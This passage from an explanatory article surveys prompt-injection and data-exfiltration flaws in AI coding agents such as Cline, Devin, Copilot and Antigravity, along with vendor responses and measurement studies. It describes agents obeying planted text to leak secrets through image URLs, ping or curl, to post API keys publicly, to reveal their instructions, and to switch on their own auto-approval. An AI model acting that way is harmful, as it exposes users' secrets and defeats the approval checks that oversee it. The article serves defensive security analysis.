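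Amazon Q Developer had the same weakness for a similar reason. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* explains that its code classed ping as "readonly", and commands in that class skipped the approval step. Ping is read-only in that it changes nothing on the disk, but it can still send data out. AWS responded by requiring approval for ping and dig.

Devin, an agent that its maker Cognition runs on a remote machine, could leak data in so many ways that closing one route would have achieved little. It had unrestricted internet access by default. In one test, instructions in a GitHub issue led it to send its environment variables to Rehberger's server using curl, a command for making web requests. Devin made several errors in the command and corrected them until the data arrived. It could also leak data by opening the attacker's address in its browser or displaying an image. Cognition had closed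 one possible route, however. Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that links Devin posted in Slack did not produce automatic previews, which would have fetched the address without a click.

Running an agent on a separate machine protects the developer's own files, but not the secrets the agent needs for its work. Those secrets have to be on the same machine as the agent, and an attacker can steal them over its internet connection.

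### The lethal trifecta and the AI Kill Chain

Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Cline had all three in Rehberger's demonstration: the .env file, the planted text in demo.md and the image request. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them stops the theft.

The first two parts are hard to remove from a coding agent, because it has to read the project and much of the project comes from strangers. A developer could keep passwords away from the agent, but the source code may itself be confidential. The third part is the easiest to restrict, at least where it consists of images that the user didn't request.

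Rehberger's "AI Kill Chain" is a sequence that starts with a prompt injection, which turns the agent into a "confused deputy", a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. The agent then calls its tools automatically. In Cline's case, the agent opened .env, a file the attacker could not open, without asking first.

The chain fits the theft in Cline only up to that point, because loading the image did not involve a tool. A maker who relied on the chain alone might require approval for every tool call and still let an image leak a password already in the conversation. The trifecta covers that case, but it models only data theft. The chain better describes attacks in which planted text makes an agent delete files or install malware.

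An approval step can also fail if the agent can switch it off. Rehberger got GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn on automatic approval, after which it could run any command. *Agentic ProbLLMs* lists this flaw as CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025.

### Were the unfixed flaws too costly to fix?

On 15 August, about halfway through the series, Willison said he thought vendors had left most of the remaining flaws open because fixing them would make the products much less useful, and that some of the products were "simply insecure as designed".

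Devin fits this fairly well. People use it because it can install software, look things up and run whatever it needs without supervision, and strict limits on internet access would get in the way. Rehberger recommended blocking access by default and letting users open what they needed, but that would still be inconvenient for a product marketed as working independently.

Cline does not fit Willison's account. The post about Cline came out twelve days after he wrote, so he could not have considered it, but OpenHands already fit poorly. Neither agent needs to load images from unknown websites to write code. One could argue that blocking images would have done little for OpenHands, since the agent could also leak data by browsing to an attacker's address. The same argument applies to Cline, because Mindgard's test showed that it could leak a key through ping.

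Cline's rivals had fixed both kinds of leak, though. Sourcegraph fixed the image leak in Amp, and AWS made ping require approval. Cline could have fixed the image leak easily, but requiring approval for ping would have taken more work because Cline has no fixed list of safe commands to remove it from.

A more ordinary explanation is that nobody was dealing with the reports. Rehberger had also sent the OpenHands flaw through the project's private GitHub channel. After 17 days without a response, he opened a public ticket, where someone confirmed that the project would look at the report. Nobody answered his later inquiries in June and July until 9 August, the day he published. Almost the same thing happened with the Cline report, including the public complaint. Cost may have played a part in both cases, but neither project told him so.

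The companies behind Amp, Cursor, Claude Code and Amazon Q all had someone reading security reports. Cognition, which makes Devin, did too, at least in the sense that it acknowledged the report within days, but Devin's users were no better protected in August than Cline's.

### The same image flaw in other products

The security company VerSprite found the flaw in Continue, another open-source VS Code extension, and reported it by email on 20 August 2025, a week before Rehberger's post on Cline. Continue's developers replied and released a fix in a test version the next day. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* confirms that the extension then asked before loading external images and restricted access to certain files. Asking first was one of the remedies Rehberger suggested to Cline, and Continue's fix shows that it was practical in an extension for the same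 editor.

VerSprite had less success with CodeGPT, a third VS Code extension. It contacted the developers by email and on Discord on 21 August but got no answer. A new version came out on 27 August, but VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* reports that it still leaked data.

Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, had the flaw in every version before 1.71.0. That version turns off the AI features in any workspace the user has not marked as trusted, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Data Exfiltration via Markdown Image Rendering in AI Chat*. This stops the attack as reported, but users must judge a project before they have examined it, and one reason to open an unfamiliar project with an AI agent is to find out what is in it. Windsurf's makers gave a similar answer to Tenable, which had found a different flaw that let a file's name carry the planted instructions. They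 said VS Code's trust prompt partly dealt with the problem, according to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*.

Google released its Antigravity editor in November 2025, after the series had widely publicized the image leak. According to Willison, a researcher soon reported the same flaw in Antigravity and said that Google had classed the report as "intended behavior". On its page for bug hunters, however, Google acknowledged that Antigravity could leak files through URLs in Markdown and that "there's no enforcement" behind the agent's caution with sensitive files, in a passage Willison quoted in a discussion copied on Brian Lovin's site. Google listed such leaks as known issues it was working on, so reporting them earned no reward.

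Researchers at 0DIN also made Antigravity leak an API key in an image address. They hid the instructions in a web page's title and wrote them to look like a broken build log. Their example is a little less alarming than Rehberger's, because the user told the agent to do what the page said. In the Cline demonstration, the user asked only for an explanation.

Blocking images does not help when the agent is allowed to publish text. In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University put an instruction in the title of a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project). Anthropic's automated code reviewer then posted its own API key as a public comment. The attackers did not need a server to receive the key because they could read it on GitHub. OODA Loop reported that the same injection worked on agents from Google and GitHub.

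### How often does planted text work?

Rehberger's posts show that each attack was possible, usually with one or two demonstrations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tried to measure how often such attacks succeed. They built AIShellJack, a program that opens a coding agent, gives it a task and records the commands it runs. They hid 314 different malicious instructions in coding rule files, which developers download to teach an agent the conventions of a programming language or project. They then asked the agent to refactor (reorganize) a codebase according to those rules.

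The tests used Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot 1.102, both from 2025, with every command approved automatically. They did not include Cline. With Cursor choosing the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one of the projects, the researchers also compared the two products using the same models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
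| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

The gap between the columns suggests that resistance to prompt injection depends on the program around a model as well as on the model itself. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap for Gemini is too large to dismiss.

The study's figures are a poor guide to Cline's image leak for several reasons. An agent is meant to follow a rule file, whereas demo.md was only a file for it to explain. The study also counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched part of the intended one, though in a manual check 89.6% of the successes carried out the whole action. The nine instructions aimed at sending data out had the lowest success rate of any category, at 55.6%.

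The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. In a smaller test with 20 of the instructions, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the framing, such as a heading that called the command a mandatory first step. One stripped-down version worked once in 20 attempts, and another never worked. Changing the developer's request made little difference. A low success rate with a crude injection is therefore weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can keep rewording it.

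A separate 2025 study, *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, tested Cline along with Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf and Trae. The researchers first tricked the agents into revealing their standing instructions through the inputs of a tool call. They then used what they learned to plant text in a tool's description and in the results it returned, and ran their own commands through major agents among those tested. The study supports the view that Cline's rivals share its basic weakness, but it did not measure leaks through images.

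### Who should carry the risk?

Rehberger's February 2026 conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, blames three design failures: relying on a model's output as a security control, isolating agents too weakly, and leaving out human checks. Cline had all three to some degree. It used its model's output to determine which terminal commands were safe, ran with the user's own access to the computer, and displayed images without requiring approval.

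The first of these is still a problem at companies that respond well to reports. Anthropic has since made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, in which a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Willison, Rehberger found an attack on it in August 2026 that worked 80% of the time. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and ran code that looked harmless but loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude's attempt.

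Rehberger also argues that vendors are shifting responsibility to their users. When he showed in 2024 that a web page could make Anthropic's computer-use agent download and run malware, Anthropic closed the report, saying a disclaimer already covered the risk. Google also relied on a disclaimer for Antigravity, according to PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. In its bulletin, AWS directed customers to its "shared responsibility models", although it had already fixed the flaws. Cline responded to Mindgard in a similar way, by promising better documentation.

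The vendors' position has some merit. No one can yet guarantee that a model will ignore planted text, and a developer who lets an agent run any command has accepted an easily understood risk. According to heise online's *39C3*, Rehberger himself said in a December 2025 talk that prompt injection has no deterministic solution, and he advised companies to run agents in isolated containers and switch off automatic approval.

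But that argument depends on users knowing what they have agreed to. Someone who turns on automatic file reading can see that Cline will read files, but can't tell from the setting that an answer in the chat box can contact a stranger's server. Vendors can also fix this part of the problem without solving prompt injection. According to heise online, Rehberger said that the vendors' fixes work even when an attacker rephrases the planted text.
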